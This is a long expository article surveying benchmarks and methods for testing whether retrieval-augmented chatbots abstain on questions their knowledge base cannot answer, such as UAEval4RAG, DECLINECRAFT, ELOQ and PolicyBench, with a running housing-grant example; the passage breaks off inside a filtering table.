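# Testing retrieval-augmented systems on questions their knowledge base cannot answer

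## What an out-of-database question is and what the test measures

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that receives passages from a document store, or knowledge base, before it answers. Organisations build these systems so that people can ask questions about a particular body of text, such as a product manual or the rules of a benefits office. An out-of-database question fits the subject of the knowledge base but has no answer in it. Users will eventually ask such questions, because no knowledge base covers everything. A system meant to answer only from its documents should then say that it lacks the information, which researchers call abstention. To find out whether a system abstains, a tester writes a set of out-of-database questions, runs them through the system and counts the abstentions.

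### How a retrieval-augmented system answers

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, named the technique and built it in a form that later systems still resemble. Their knowledge base was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which they cut into chunks of 100 words, 21 million in all. An encoder network turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another encoder did the same for the question. The retriever is the component that ranks chunks by their match to the question. In this design it gave chunk z a probability, for question x, that grows with the inner product of their embeddings d(z) and q(x):

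p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The top few chunks then went to a text generator together with the question, and the generator wrote the answer.

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) note in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that builders can instead place the chunks in the prompt of an existing model, which saves computing and data preparation. The paper divides the system into an indexing process, usually done in advance, and a query process that runs for every question. Chunk size is chosen during indexing. Very small chunks make some questions impossible to answer, and long ones bring in noise. At query time the system may reword the question, reorder the retrieved chunks with a second model (reranking) and drop some to fit the prompt.

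In the *DECLINECRAFT* test, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) indexed 2,642 pages of the wiki for the video game Minecraft as 11,612 chunks of about 1,500 characters. Their default retriever combines keyword matching with embedding similarity and passes five chunks to the model. The model must base any judgement that the answer is missing on those five chunks.

The model can also state much of what it learned in training, its parametric memory, without any document. Its training data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cut-off, which may differ from the date of the knowledge base. Using this memory, the system built by Lewis and colleagues reached 11.8% accuracy on questions in Natural Questions, a public question set, for which no retrieved document contained the answer. They listed this as an advantage over systems that copy answers out of passages, which would have scored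 zero, but someone who wants answers from the documents alone would consider it a fault.

In an invented example, a housing agency runs a chatbot over its tenants' handbook, which staff last updated in March. The handbook covers deposits, repairs, damp and an insulation grant of up to £2,000. In June the agency introduces a damp-repair grant of up to £1,200, and in July a tenant asks the chatbot how much that grant pays. The handbook doesn't contain the answer, but the retriever will find many passages that look useful, including the £2,000 figure for the insulation grant.

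In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) built a test from public information on four areas of Singapore government policy: immigration services, pensions, health insurance and driver education. They chose policy chatbots because tolerance for error is low in that setting, so a chatbot should either answer correctly or abstain.

### The definition

The term comes from *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2025), which introduces UAEval4RAG, a framework that generates unanswerable requests for any knowledge base and scores a system's responses to them. The paper defines an out-of-database request as one that is relevant to the knowledge base but has no answer in it. UAEval4RAG also covers five other kinds of unanswerable request: those that leave out essential information, rest on a false assumption, make no sense, need a format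 the system does not support (such as a photo from a text-only chatbot), or could cause harm if fulfilled.

In most of those five kinds, the request itself is flawed. The tenant's question is not, and anyone in the agency's grants office could answer it in a sentence. But it is easy to confuse with the false-assumption kind, because someone with only the March handbook cannot tell a grant introduced in June from one that never existed. A chatbot that replies "there is no damp-repair grant" is therefore making a claim its documents cannot support. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and distinguish it from abstention.

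*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fully unanswerable questions from partially unanswerable ones, where the knowledge base holds relevant information but lacks at least one fact needed for a complete answer. "Which pays more, the insulation grant or the damp-repair grant?" is partially unanswerable from the March handbook, which contains only half of the comparison. Having that half probably makes the missing half easier to overlook.

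### From single passages to whole knowledge bases

Tests of this sort are older than retrieval-augmented systems. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) released SQuAD 2.0, which extends a reading test in which a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. Its paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the plausible wrong answer.

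The best model the team tried scored 66.3 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any other response earns none. The model's score was closer to the 48.9 it would have earned by abstaining on every question than to the human score of 89.5. As expected from the design, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted one. When the team instead used unanswerable questions that a program had made by pairing questions with similar paragraphs or by replacing words, the best scores were at least 15.4 points higher.

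Models soon caught up on SQuAD 2.0. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports a score of 83 in 2019 for a system based on the language model BERT and trained on extra unanswerable questions. But SQuAD 2.0 gives the model the whole source, a single paragraph that a person can check in a minute or so, and the model needs no retriever. A knowledge base of thousands of pages can't be checked that quickly, and the model depends on a retriever to find the relevant passages. Tests such as UAEval4RAG and DECLINECRAFT had to deal with both problems.

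Retrieval also limits what an irrelevant question can test. If a tester asks the housing chatbot who won a football final, the retriever still returns its five best matches, none of them about football, and the model declines. That refusal shows only that the model can detect a mismatch of subject. Peng and colleagues criticise earlier collections of general unanswerable requests for this reason. Systems reject those requests because retrieval found nothing relevant, which isn't evidence that they recognised a request they should turn down. The damp-repair question is a better test because the five chunks it retrieves concern damp, repairs and grant limits, so a mismatch of subject can't explain a refusal.

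Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage without the answer pulls a model into answering. They gave the model a question q and a single such passage p, with an instruction to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain the answer, and defined the distracting effect as

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A value near 0 means the model almost certainly abstains, and a value near 1 means it almost certainly answers. Passages the retriever ranked higher had a larger effect on average, and the trend was similar across the seven models tested. Among the top-ranked passages, adding a reranker made the effect even larger. Passages that the retriever wrongly ranks as relevant therefore tend to mislead the model too, so gaps in the knowledge base are hardest to handle when it contains closely related material.

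DECLINECRAFT deliberately exploits this. Each of its questions opens with a short scenario drawn from older wiki pages, and for 71.3% of its unanswerable questions the retriever returned at least one of the chunks behind the scenario. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested abstained more often. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a test that still uses the easier design, in which three models received five non-relevant documents with each unanswerable question. A good result on that test is useful, but it doesn't show how the same models would handle the insulation grant question.

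### Three ways for an answer to go missing

When the chatbot replies "I don't know", the tenant cannot tell why. Barnett and colleagues listed failures from three systems, for research, teaching and biomedical questions, and several of these failures look the same to a user. The documents may not contain the answer, as with the damp-repair grant. They may contain it in a chunk that ranked too low. For example, if the tenant asks about the insulation grant and the chunk with the £2,000 figure ranks eighth, a system that passes only the top five chunks to the model will leave it out. Or the model may receive the chunk but fail to extract the figure, typically because the surrounding text is noisy or contradictory.

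Each of these can produce an "I don't know" or a wrong amount, but "I don't know" is the right outcome for the system as a whole only with the damp-repair grant. If the £2,000 chunk ranked eighth, the retriever failed and the model was right to abstain. If the chunk was in the prompt, the model failed by abstaining.

Models lack the information to answer supposedly answerable questions often enough to matter. DECLINECRAFT includes 700 questions that its knowledge base does answer, and the retriever delivered the chunk with the answer for 91.0% of them. For the other 63 or so, the model never received the intended chunk. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap in MuSiQue, a public set of questions that require several facts. They sampled only questions that the dataset labels answerable and used a language model to check whether the passages supplied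 with each one contain enough information for a definite answer. 55.4% of the sample failed the check. (The checking model agreed with human labels 93% of the time on a small, deliberately hard set.) They also found that models give wrong answers to a fair number of questions whose passages are sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not eliminate wrong answers.

Their definition of sufficiency applies to a question and the few passages supplied with it. An out-of-database test has a stricter requirement, that no passage anywhere in the knowledge base supplies the answer. It also needs control questions of the same kind whose answers are in the base. Without them, a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to every tenant would get a perfect score.

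### What the base holds and what the model remembers

Even when the tester is sure that the knowledge base lacks an answer, the model may still have it in memory. An answer can therefore be only in the knowledge base, only in the model's memory, in both, or in neither, and these four cases are useful for different things.

| | Model can answer from memory | Model cannot answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
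| **Answer in the knowledge base** | Reveals little about retrieval, since a correct answer could come from either source | Reveals whether the system finds and uses its documents, and whether it abstains too much |
| **Answer not in the knowledge base** | Reveals whether the system keeps to its documents; the right response depends on the rule it works under | Reveals whether the system recognises that it lacks the answer; abstention is right under either rule |

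A question's row depends on the documents, its column on the model. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sorted questions from public datasets in a similar way. To settle what a model had in memory, they put each question to it several times without documents and checked whether the share of correct answers passed a threshold. For LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, the Natural Questions items split into 204 that both memory and the retrieved passages could answer, 40 for memory alone, 2,125 for the passages alone and 1,241 for neither. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the memory-only group grew from 1,109 to 1,978 when they switched to the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model. The questions were the same. A tester who swaps in a newer or larger model therefore cannot assume that last year's unanswerable questions are still beyond its memory. (Sun and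 colleagues looked only at the top three retrieved passages, so their split counts a fact elsewhere in Wikipedia as missing. An out-of-database test counts it as present.)

Scoring is difficult when the knowledge base lacks an answer that the model remembers from training. Suppose the agency moves its chatbot to a newer model whose training data include the June announcement, and the chatbot replies, correctly, that the damp-repair grant pays up to £1,200. This is a failure under a rule that accepts only answers supported by the documents. Foo and colleagues apply that rule to high-stakes uses because nobody knows well where a model's memory stops being reliable. Peng and colleagues likewise count an answer as unacceptable if it does not acknowledge that the data are insufficient. If the rule also allows answers from memory, £1,200 is correct. Thakur and colleagues let their systems use both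 sources, Joren and colleagues describe ideal behaviour as using both, and Sun and colleagues treat "I don't know" as overly conservative when the model can answer from memory.

Researchers still disagree about how to score answers that a model draws from its training data rather than the knowledge base, so a tester has to choose a rule before interpreting the scores. The choice doesn't matter when the answer is in neither source. For example, if a grant was introduced in June, the knowledge base doesn't cover it, and the model's training data end in the spring, the model should decline to answer questions about it under any rule.

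## Writing questions from newer material outside the knowledge base

The damp-repair question works as a test because the grant is real and newer than the handbook. A tester who needs hundreds of such questions can take documents published after the knowledge base was compiled, pick facts from them, and write questions that those facts answer. For example, the agency's June announcement gives the grant amount as £1,200, so the tester can ask how much the grant pays. That amount is also the reference answer, which testers later compare with a system's response.

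The method relies on newer documents containing new facts, but much of their content repeats older ones. It therefore needs a verifier, either a model or a person, to check whether the knowledge base already answers each candidate question.

### Searching the news for the knowledge base's own topics

Peng and colleagues designed UAEval4RAG so that the user supplies only a knowledge base, a sample size and the kinds of unanswerable request wanted. To make out-of-database requests, a language model reads text from the knowledge base and lists three to five key phrases. Its instructions are to pick the most distinctive phrases and keep to a given topic. The paper's examples are "Disney" and "the start of the Disney company". A crawler then collects the latest news on those phrases, and a model turns each article into one question with its answer. The question goes into the test if the verifier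 finds no answer in the most similar chunks of the knowledge base.

The process needs no human labour and scales easily. Liu and colleagues later ran it on two large public collections and obtained 7,559 questions.

For the tenants' handbook, the key phrases might be "damp repairs" and "insulation grant". A news search for "insulation grant" could find the agency's own announcement, but it could just as easily find another city's scheme or an advertisement from an insulation firm. Questions written from any of these would probably pass the verifier, since the handbook doesn't answer them. The verifier tests only whether the answer is missing, so the questions' relevance depends entirely on the key phrases and the search engine.

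Peng and colleagues' printed example of an out-of-database request shows how far the search can drift from the knowledge base. It asks for a step-by-step guide to creating a social media account with Wheel of Names, an online tool that spins a wheel to pick a random name. The knowledge bases in the study were collections of Wikipedia articles, while the source text for this request reads like promotional copy for the tool. The accompanying explanation says the request can be answered from the news but not from the original knowledge base. It is doubtful that the news answers it, because the printed passage describes customising and spinning the wheel and doesn't mention opening accounts. A system could decline this request for the same reason that the housing chatbot declines a question about football.

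It is hard to know how common such cases are. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and judged that 92% fitted their category, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for out-of-database requests.

### Splitting one source by date

A tester can avoid most of this drift by taking the old and new material from the same source. For DECLINECRAFT, Thakur and colleagues built the knowledge base from the 2,642 Minecraft wiki pages described earlier, as they stood on 31 March 2025. They then collected 170 pages that editors created after that date, the latest in September 2026. The tested systems cannot search these later pages, which only supply facts for unanswerable questions. Both sets describe the same game in the same format, so a fact from a later page nearly always fits the knowledge base's subject.

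A generator model writes each question in four steps. A real test item about horse armour shows how the steps connect.

1. **Scenario.** The generator receives three random chunks from the earlier pages and describes, in under 30 words, a situation a player might be in. In this item, the player is riding a horse across the plains and preparing to leap a fence gate.
2. **Target chunk.** An embedding search finds the ten chunks from the later pages that are most similar to the scenario. The program removes technical pages and picks at random from the best five that remain. Here it picked a chunk about copper horse armour, whose wiki page dates from 29 July 2025.
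3. **Fact.** The generator compares the target chunk with the three most similar chunks from the earlier pages and lists up to six facts that only the newer text contains. The program chooses one at random, in this case that copper horse armour gives 4 armour points.
4. **Question.** The generator writes one question that the fact answers, without hinting at the answer, and the program appends it to the scenario. The player asks how many armour points copper horse armour will provide.

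The knowledge base has pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, each with a different number of points. A system that receives those pages could give any of the four numbers as a plausible wrong answer, just as the housing chatbot could give the £2,000 insulation grant.

The same generator writes the answerable controls by the same steps, except that the target chunk comes from the earlier pages. The comparison text in step 3 is then the three chunks behind the scenario, so that the scenario doesn't give the answer away. One control puts the player on a newly tamed horse and asks what a skeleton horse drops when killed. The knowledge base contains the answer, bones.

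Long pages could easily supply most of the questions in a test like this. Half of the later pages have at most two chunks, while the longest has 64. Thakur and colleagues therefore allowed at most 2 questions per chunk and 10 per page, so the test's 300 unanswerable questions must come from at least 30 pages. The test also has 700 answerable questions.

Few sources suit this method, because it needs dated versions of every page and a subject that grows by adding entirely new things. A game wiki has both. The housing agency may introduce two grants a year, which would supply only a handful of questions, so its tester would have to find the rest elsewhere. Thakur and colleagues note that other subjects may have poor version histories or no regular updates.

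Staying so close to the subject also lets a model guess some answers. The later pages describe new copper tools, and a player might ask whether one of them accepts an enchantment that the iron version does. A model can answer correctly by analogy. Thakur and colleagues kept such questions because neither the earlier pages nor the model's training establishes the answer.

### Questions that need several facts

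Liu and colleagues object that UAEval4RAG's questions test only simple recall and that testers cannot adjust their difficulty. Their own pipeline produces unanswerable questions, called CRUMQs, that would take several reasoning steps, or hops, to answer. "How much does the damp-repair grant pay?" takes one hop, while the earlier question about which of the two grants pays more takes at least two.

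Liu and colleagues start with a document collection that comes with user requests and a list of the documents known to be relevant to each one. A model extracts topics from the requests, then narrower topics from the relevant documents. For each topic, the pipeline fetches the 200 most closely related recent articles from Google News and five repositories of scientific papers, including PubMed. It splits these articles and the relevant documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model discards every chunk that is irrelevant to the topic and the request.

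The pipeline then assembles groups of two to six chunks, each with at least one chunk from the new articles, and a model writes up to ten questions per group that draw on more than one chunk. The composition of the group determines which of the two kinds described earlier the question belongs to:

- If every chunk comes from outside the knowledge base, the question is **fully unanswerable**. Suppose the June announcement sets a September deadline for the damp-repair grant and requires a survey, and a July newsletter warns that surveys take ten weeks. "What is the latest date to book a survey and still apply?" needs both documents, and the March handbook contains neither.
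- If at least one chunk comes from the knowledge base, the question is **partially unanswerable**. Suppose the announcement also states that a household may receive no more than £2,500 in grants a year. "After the full insulation grant, how much can a tenant still claim for damp repairs?" needs the handbook's £2,000 and the announcement's limit.

A group of n chunks, where n ranges from 2 to 6, can include 1 to n outside chunks, so there are 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 possible mixes. The five mixes with only outside chunks yield fully unanswerable questions, and the other fifteen yield partially unanswerable ones. The team kept at most 50 groups for each mix because the number of possible groups would otherwise become unmanageable. A tester can change the mix to control how much of the necessary information the knowledge base holds.

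Partially unanswerable questions complicate abstention. A flat "I don't know" to the question about the two grants would be safe but would withhold useful information. The most helpful response is that the insulation grant pays up to £2,000 and that the documents contain nothing on the damp-repair grant or a yearly limit. The worst is a confident sum with an invented limit, which may look well supported because half of it comes from the handbook. Partially unanswerable questions seem different enough from fully unanswerable ones to be scored separately. Liu and colleagues break their results down by number of hops but not by how much of the answer is missing.

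A model asked for a multi-hop question may write one that can be answered from a single chunk. To catch these, a model with access to all the documents writes out the reasoning behind each answer and counts the hops, and the pipeline drops questions that don't have the intended number. Another model then rates the remaining questions from 0 to 2 on whether answering them requires the documents, whether the documents contain enough information, and whether the answer is correct and unique. The pipeline keeps only questions that score at least 1 on every rating. This left 3,048 questions over NeuCLIR and TREC RAG 2025, two collections that researchers use to test retrieval.

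Liu and colleagues also checked whether models could answer several-hop questions without connecting the facts, for example because the passages contain only one date and the question asks for a date. Using an existing probe for this disconnected reasoning, they estimated that it could account for at most 23.6% of models' performance on their questions, compared with as much as 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set. The models had all the necessary documents in this test, so it measures how well the questions are built, not how often systems abstain. In the abstention tests, systems gave fewer acceptable responses as the number of hops rose, which suggests that the hop count controls difficulty.

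### Questions from imagined claims

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, also start with recent news, but their questions concern things the articles leave out. (The first author is not the Peng of UAEval4RAG.) They call these questions out-of-scope, and had in mind a user who knows little about a subject and asks about something that a document on it could plausibly cover but doesn't.

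They gathered 2,000 news articles from January to September 2024, 200 on each of ten topics such as sport and science, and kept roughly the first 300 words of each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then worked through every article as follows:

1. It lists the article's main claims, and the program sorts them into groups, for example three.
2. The program hides one group. The model reads the remaining claims and guesses what the hidden ones could have been, and its guesses replace the originals. The program does the same with each of the other groups.
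3. The whole procedure repeats for several rounds.
4. The model removes any guess that the article or its original claims support.
5. It writes a question of 13 to 18 words about each remaining guess, then filters out questions that the article answers.

By the end of the first round, guesses have replaced all the original claims. From then on, the model bases new guesses on its earlier ones, so the list moves away from what the article contains while staying on its topic. For the June announcement, the method might hide the claim that the grant covers mould removal, and the model might guess that the grant covers ventilation fans. The question could then be "Which fans qualify?", something a tenant might well ask.

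The method produced about 10,200 out-of-scope questions and some 9,000 in-scope ones, which the articles do answer, for around $80. Two annotators labelled each question in a sample of 216, and further annotators settled the disagreements. The generated label, in-scope or out-of-scope, was correct for 94.91% of the sample, or all but 11 questions.

The out-of-scope questions also stay close to their source articles. The team searched all 2,000 articles with each question, using five retrievers. Depending on the retriever, the source article ranked first for 46% to 56% of questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%.

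However, ELOQ checked each question only against its own source article. Another article in the collection may contain the answer, for example if both cover the same football match. The questions are therefore reliable for testing a model that receives only the source article. To use them as out-of-database questions for the full collection, a tester would also have to search the other 1,999 articles for answers.

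A more basic limitation is that nobody knows whether the guesses are true. One of the paper's example questions, based on a September 2024 article about injured American football players, is how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him in 2020 "despite his lack of speed". The article doesn't mention the draft, so the question is out of scope. But the draft was four years old by then, and a model could know a good deal about it from training. The lack of speed is part of a guess, so a response that challenged it might be correct. Questions like this test whether a system keeps to its document, but they have no reference answer and are less suitable for testing whether it recognises missing knowledge.

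### Comparing the four designs

| | UAEval4RAG | CRUMQs | DECLINECRAFT | ELOQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newer material** | Latest news | Recent news and scientific papers | Wiki pages created after 31 March 2025 | News from January to September 2024 |
| **Link to the subject** | Key phrases from the base | Topics, plus a relevance filter | Same wiki, and similarity to a scenario | Guesses based on the article's own claims |
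| **Facts per question** | Usually one | Usually several | One | One |
| **Verifier looks for the answer in** | The knowledge base | The knowledge base | The knowledge base | The source article |
| **Reference answer** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Splitting a source by date seems the best choice for an organisation testing its own chatbot, if the source allows it, because the questions then resemble what users will ask after the next update. Otherwise, a news search with a relevance filter is a reasonable substitute. Multi-hop questions are worth the extra effort if users ask them, as a tenant choosing between grants probably would but someone looking up a repair hotline would not.

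### Old facts in new documents, and new facts in old ones

A new document can contain old facts. When Thakur and colleagues compared three candidate generators, the verifier rejected between 17.3% and 20.2% of each one's draft unanswerable questions because earlier wiki pages already stated the fact, even though the generator had compared the new chunk with its three closest older chunks and listed only what seemed new. The June announcement might similarly remind tenants that the insulation grant pays £2,000, and a pipeline that didn't check older documents carefully would turn that sentence into an "unanswerable" question. Ordinary news articles may well have this problem more often than wiki pages, because they tend to include background for readers who missed the earlier story.

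Older documents can also mention future changes. If the agency had publicised the damp-repair grant in February, the March handbook could already include the amount. Thakur and colleagues dropped pages on proposed features from the earlier part of the wiki, along with sections headed "Upcoming". *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of how models use search results, asks only about facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cut-off among the models it tested, and excludes any change announced before 1 February. A tester working on government policy would need a similar rule, since governments often publish amounts months before they take effect.

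Revised facts are harder to classify than new ones. Suppose the agency raises the insulation grant to £2,500 in July, but the handbook still gives £2,000. A chatbot that repeats the old figure has followed its documents but misinformed the tenant, and nothing in the handbook shows that the answer is stale. The system has a fair chance of detecting that information is missing only when the handbook has a gap, as it does for the damp-repair grant. DECLINECRAFT avoids revised facts by excluding every page that existed before the split, even if editors updated it later.

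*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which tests models on German law, seeks out revised facts. Its pipeline pairs an amended provision with its previous version, and a model confirms that the change affects a substantive detail, such as a deadline or an amount. The model then writes a case set after the amendment, so that the correct answer depends on the new version. This is a good way to find out whether a model relies on outdated law. If the knowledge base holds the old version, though, the questions don't test abstention the way the damp-repair question does.

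UAEval4RAG appears to let the two kinds mix. Its verifier answers each question from the old base and compares the result with the answer from the news, treating a mismatch as evidence that the base lacks the answer. In one example from the verifier's instructions, the base yields a Disney report for the year ending in October 2021, the news answer has October 2023, and the base's answer is judged wrong. By that standard, the question about the increased insulation grant would enter the test as out-of-database. A tester who uses this pipeline should separate such questions out, or at least count them.

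Newer material also loses some of its value once models have trained on it. By late 2026, ELOQ's articles are more than two years old, and a model with the February 2026 cut-off could have been trained on the page on copper horse armour. Thakur and colleagues planned for this, and anyone can rebuild DECLINECRAFT with a later split as the game grows.

### Malformed questions

A verifier that checks only whether an answer is missing will pass any question about something that doesn't exist, because no document answers it. Thakur and colleagues read all 300 of their unanswerable questions and removed 21 (7%) that had passed the automated checks. Some named invented items, such as a "steel and fire striker". One had a creeper, a monster that attacks by exploding, wielding a diamond sword, and another concerned a spin-off game. The team replaced them with unused candidates. Keeping such questions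 would have distorted the scores, since a model that correctly replied "there is no such item" would have received the same mark as one that wrongly denied that copper horse armour exists.

Other oddities don't affect the labels but make the test less realistic. In one question that Thakur and colleagues print, a player gliding through the air aims a firework rocket at their own feet for extra speed, then asks about the distinct archetypes of the Sulfur Cube. The creature is real but missing from the earlier pages, and the question has a definite answer. However, hardly any players would ask it in that situation. Only 712 later chunks were available, so the closest match to a scenario is sometimes a poor one.

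## Creating gaps by removing documents, and using gaps already there

A tester without a steady supply of newer documents can take a question that the knowledge base answers, delete the text containing the answer, and ask the question again. The housing agency's existing handbook could supply hundreds of questions this way. Each question is on topic, the deleted text provides the reference answer, and restoring the text turns the same question into an answerable control. The hard part is making sure the deletion removes the answer, because the same information often appears in more than one place.

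### Leaving out one entry at a time

Foo and colleagues wrote a program, KnowOrNot, that automates this method, and used it to build PolicyBench, their test on Singapore government policy. The program works in four steps:

1. **Split the text into facts.** The program cuts the source into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into one or more facts that make sense on their own. The model skips facts that depend on a picture, sign or table.
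2. **Write the questions.** For each fact, the model writes one question with a single checkable answer, using nothing but that fact.
3. **Filter out near-duplicates.** One filter scores how distinctive each entry's keywords are and drops the least distinctive. The other compares embeddings and keeps an entry only if its cosine distance from every entry already kept is at least 0.3, where 0 means identical.
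4. **Remove and ask.** The surviving question-and-answer pairs become the knowledge base. The program asks each question with that question's own pair withheld, then restores the pair and moves on to the next.

This is a leave-one-out design. With 100 entries, the model is tested with 100 slightly different knowledge bases of 99 entries each. The same pairs serve as both test set and knowledge base, so a near-duplicate that the filter drops is in neither and can't give away the answer to another question.

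The design depends on the entries being independent of each other. Let Fᵢ be a fact, Aᵢ the right answer to the question written from it, and P(Aᵢ | F) the probability that the model gives that answer when it receives fact F. Foo and colleagues require that

P(Aᵢ | Fᵢ) ≈ 1, and P(Aᵢ | Fⱼ) ≈ 0 for every j ≠ i

A question's own fact almost always leads to the right answer, and no other fact does. The authors conclude that a model given context only from the remaining entries has almost no chance of answering correctly and should therefore abstain.

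### When another entry gives the answer away

Suppose the tenants' handbook yields these two entries:

- How much does the insulation grant pay? Up to £2,000.
- How long must a tenant who has received the full £2,000 for insulation wait before applying again? Five years.

One question is about an amount and the other is about a period, so both could well pass the filters. But when the program withholds the first entry, the second still reveals the amount. A chatbot that replies "£2,000" has read its documents correctly, but the test penalizes it for not abstaining. The filters measure how similar two entries are, which is a poor guide to whether one implies the other.

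Several entries together can also imply the removed answer. If one entry lists the boiler grant as £1,500 and another lists the insulation grant as £500 more, a model that receives both can work out that the insulation grant is £2,000. The condition compares the removed fact with only one other fact at a time, so it can hold for every pair of entries even when the remaining entries together imply the answer. The risk is greatest when the model receives all the remaining entries at once.

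Removing an entry from the published driving questions, *BTT QA*, may not make its question unanswerable. One question is about the penalty for exceeding the speed limit by up to 20 km/h, and its reference answer is only that this is an offence. According to another entry, failing to comply with prohibitory signs is an offence. If the first entry is removed, a model that counts a speed limit sign as prohibitory can still work out the answer from the second.

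A simpler flaw is that some of the driving questions contain their own answers. One asks for the maximum speed in a zone with a 40 km/h speed limit sign, and another asks for the maximum width of vehicle allowed past a sign that bans vehicles wider than 2.3 metres. A third asks what to do when a situation requires reduced speed, and the answer is to slow down. Removing the matching entry doesn't make these questions unanswerable. At least five of the 55 are like this, and a person reading the list would catch them in a few minutes.

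### What PolicyBench found

PolicyBench has 331 questions: 135 on immigration services, 112 on pensions, 29 on health insurance and 55 on driver education. Foo and colleagues chose the four areas to vary in complexity and in whether the knowledge is general or niche. They classed immigration as complex and general, health insurance as complex and niche, driver education as simple and general, and pensions as simple and niche.

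They tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with three prompts. The basic prompt asks for a citation and tells the model to reply "no citation" if it finds no relevant fact. The conservative prompt tells it to rely strictly on the context and otherwise reply "I don't know". The opinion prompt presents the context as somebody's views and asks what that person would say. Earlier research had found that this framing keeps models closer to their context.

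The team tested four context settings: no context, all the remaining entries, the five entries closest to the question, and the five closest to a set of invented answers. The last method, called HyDE, has a model make up three possible answers and searches with the average of their embeddings. The conservative and opinion prompts need a context, so there are ten combinations of prompt and context setting.

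In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4o abstained. The second is the percentage of its remaining responses that were at least partly correct.

| Context supplied | Basic prompt | Conservative prompt | Opinion prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 / 24.0 | not run | not run |
| All remaining entries | 26.6 / 26.3 | 49.2 / 25.0 | 32.0 / 28.0 |
| Five closest to the question | 40.2 / 29.8 | 60.7 / 33.1 | 38.4 / 26.0 |
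| Five closest to invented answers | 39.0 / 22.8 | 60.1 / 27.3 | 39.3 / 24.9 |

With the five closest entries, switching from the basic to the conservative prompt raised abstention from 40.2% to 60.7%. Even with this combination, which was the best, GPT-4o answered 130 questions despite explicit instructions to say "I don't know". Of those answers, 87 were mostly wrong, or about a quarter of all the questions.

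Under every prompt, GPT-4o abstained less often when it received all the remaining entries than when it received five. A larger context contains more related material to build an answer from, and also more entries that might imply the removed fact. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a tester could by reading a sample of the answers.

Abstention also varied by area. With the conservative prompt and the five closest entries, it was 84% for driving, 69% for health insurance, 58% for immigration and 51% for pensions. Foo and colleagues attribute this to how complex and specialised each area is, but the origin of the questions may explain it just as well. They took the immigration and pension questions directly from government FAQ pages, and used fact extraction only for health insurance and driving. In all nine combinations with a context, GPT-4o abstained more on both extracted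 sets than on either FAQ set. The FAQ entries are also about two and a half times as long on average, judging by the file sizes in GovTech's *PolicyBench*, and a longer entry is more likely to contain something that resembles an answer to a neighbouring question.

The paper highlights that half of the health insurance answers were at least partly correct, but this is only four answers out of eight, because there were 29 questions and the abstention rate was 72%. The correctness labels are also less reliable than the abstention labels. The judge, another language model, agreed with people on abstention in 99% of 338 sampled responses, but on correctness in only 86% of 206.

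The version of GPT-4o in the experiment dates from November 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, where two of the paper's three authors worked, has continued the test through its *Responsible AI Bench*, last run in August 2026. It uses the same 331 questions with the conservative prompt and two of the context methods. The site lists 79 models with an average score of 58%, and scores on its 50-model leaderboard range from 24% to 70%.

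Those scores aren't abstention rates. An earlier version of the page, GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*, lists an average of the abstention rates and the accuracy of the answers given. The same average for GPT-4o in the original experiment would be about 40%. If the formula hasn't changed, the typical model on the site scores moderately higher than GPT-4o did.

### Removing articles from a full-size index

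PolicyBench avoids much of the repetition in real documents by building a small knowledge base from filtered pairs. To test how a deployed chatbot behaves, a tester has to remove the answer from the actual, unfiltered documents, which may repeat it in several places.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) created gaps in an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, using a retriever that ranks passages by keywords. They took questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from HotpotQA, whose questions usually need two articles. They tested search agents, which are models that write their own search queries and can search up to eight times per question. They ran each question once with the index intact and once with a filter that hid every passage from the question's source articles, usually about 30 passages. They call the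 missing material an index hole.

Wikipedia often states a fact in several articles, so hiding the source articles may not be enough. The team therefore applied a series of rules, and few questions survived them:

| Rule, applied in order | Natural Questions left | HotpotQA questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 2,837 | 5,918 |
| The answer has a suitable type and length | 2,402 | 5,166 |
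| All source articles are in the index | 2,063 | 4,211 |
| A source passage contains the wording of the answer | 1,989 | 4,035 |
| At most 2,000 passages contain that wording | 1,281 | 2,935 |
| A source passage with the answer ranks in the top 20 | 748 | 1,634 |
| None of the 50 best remaining passages contains the answer | 257 | 783 |

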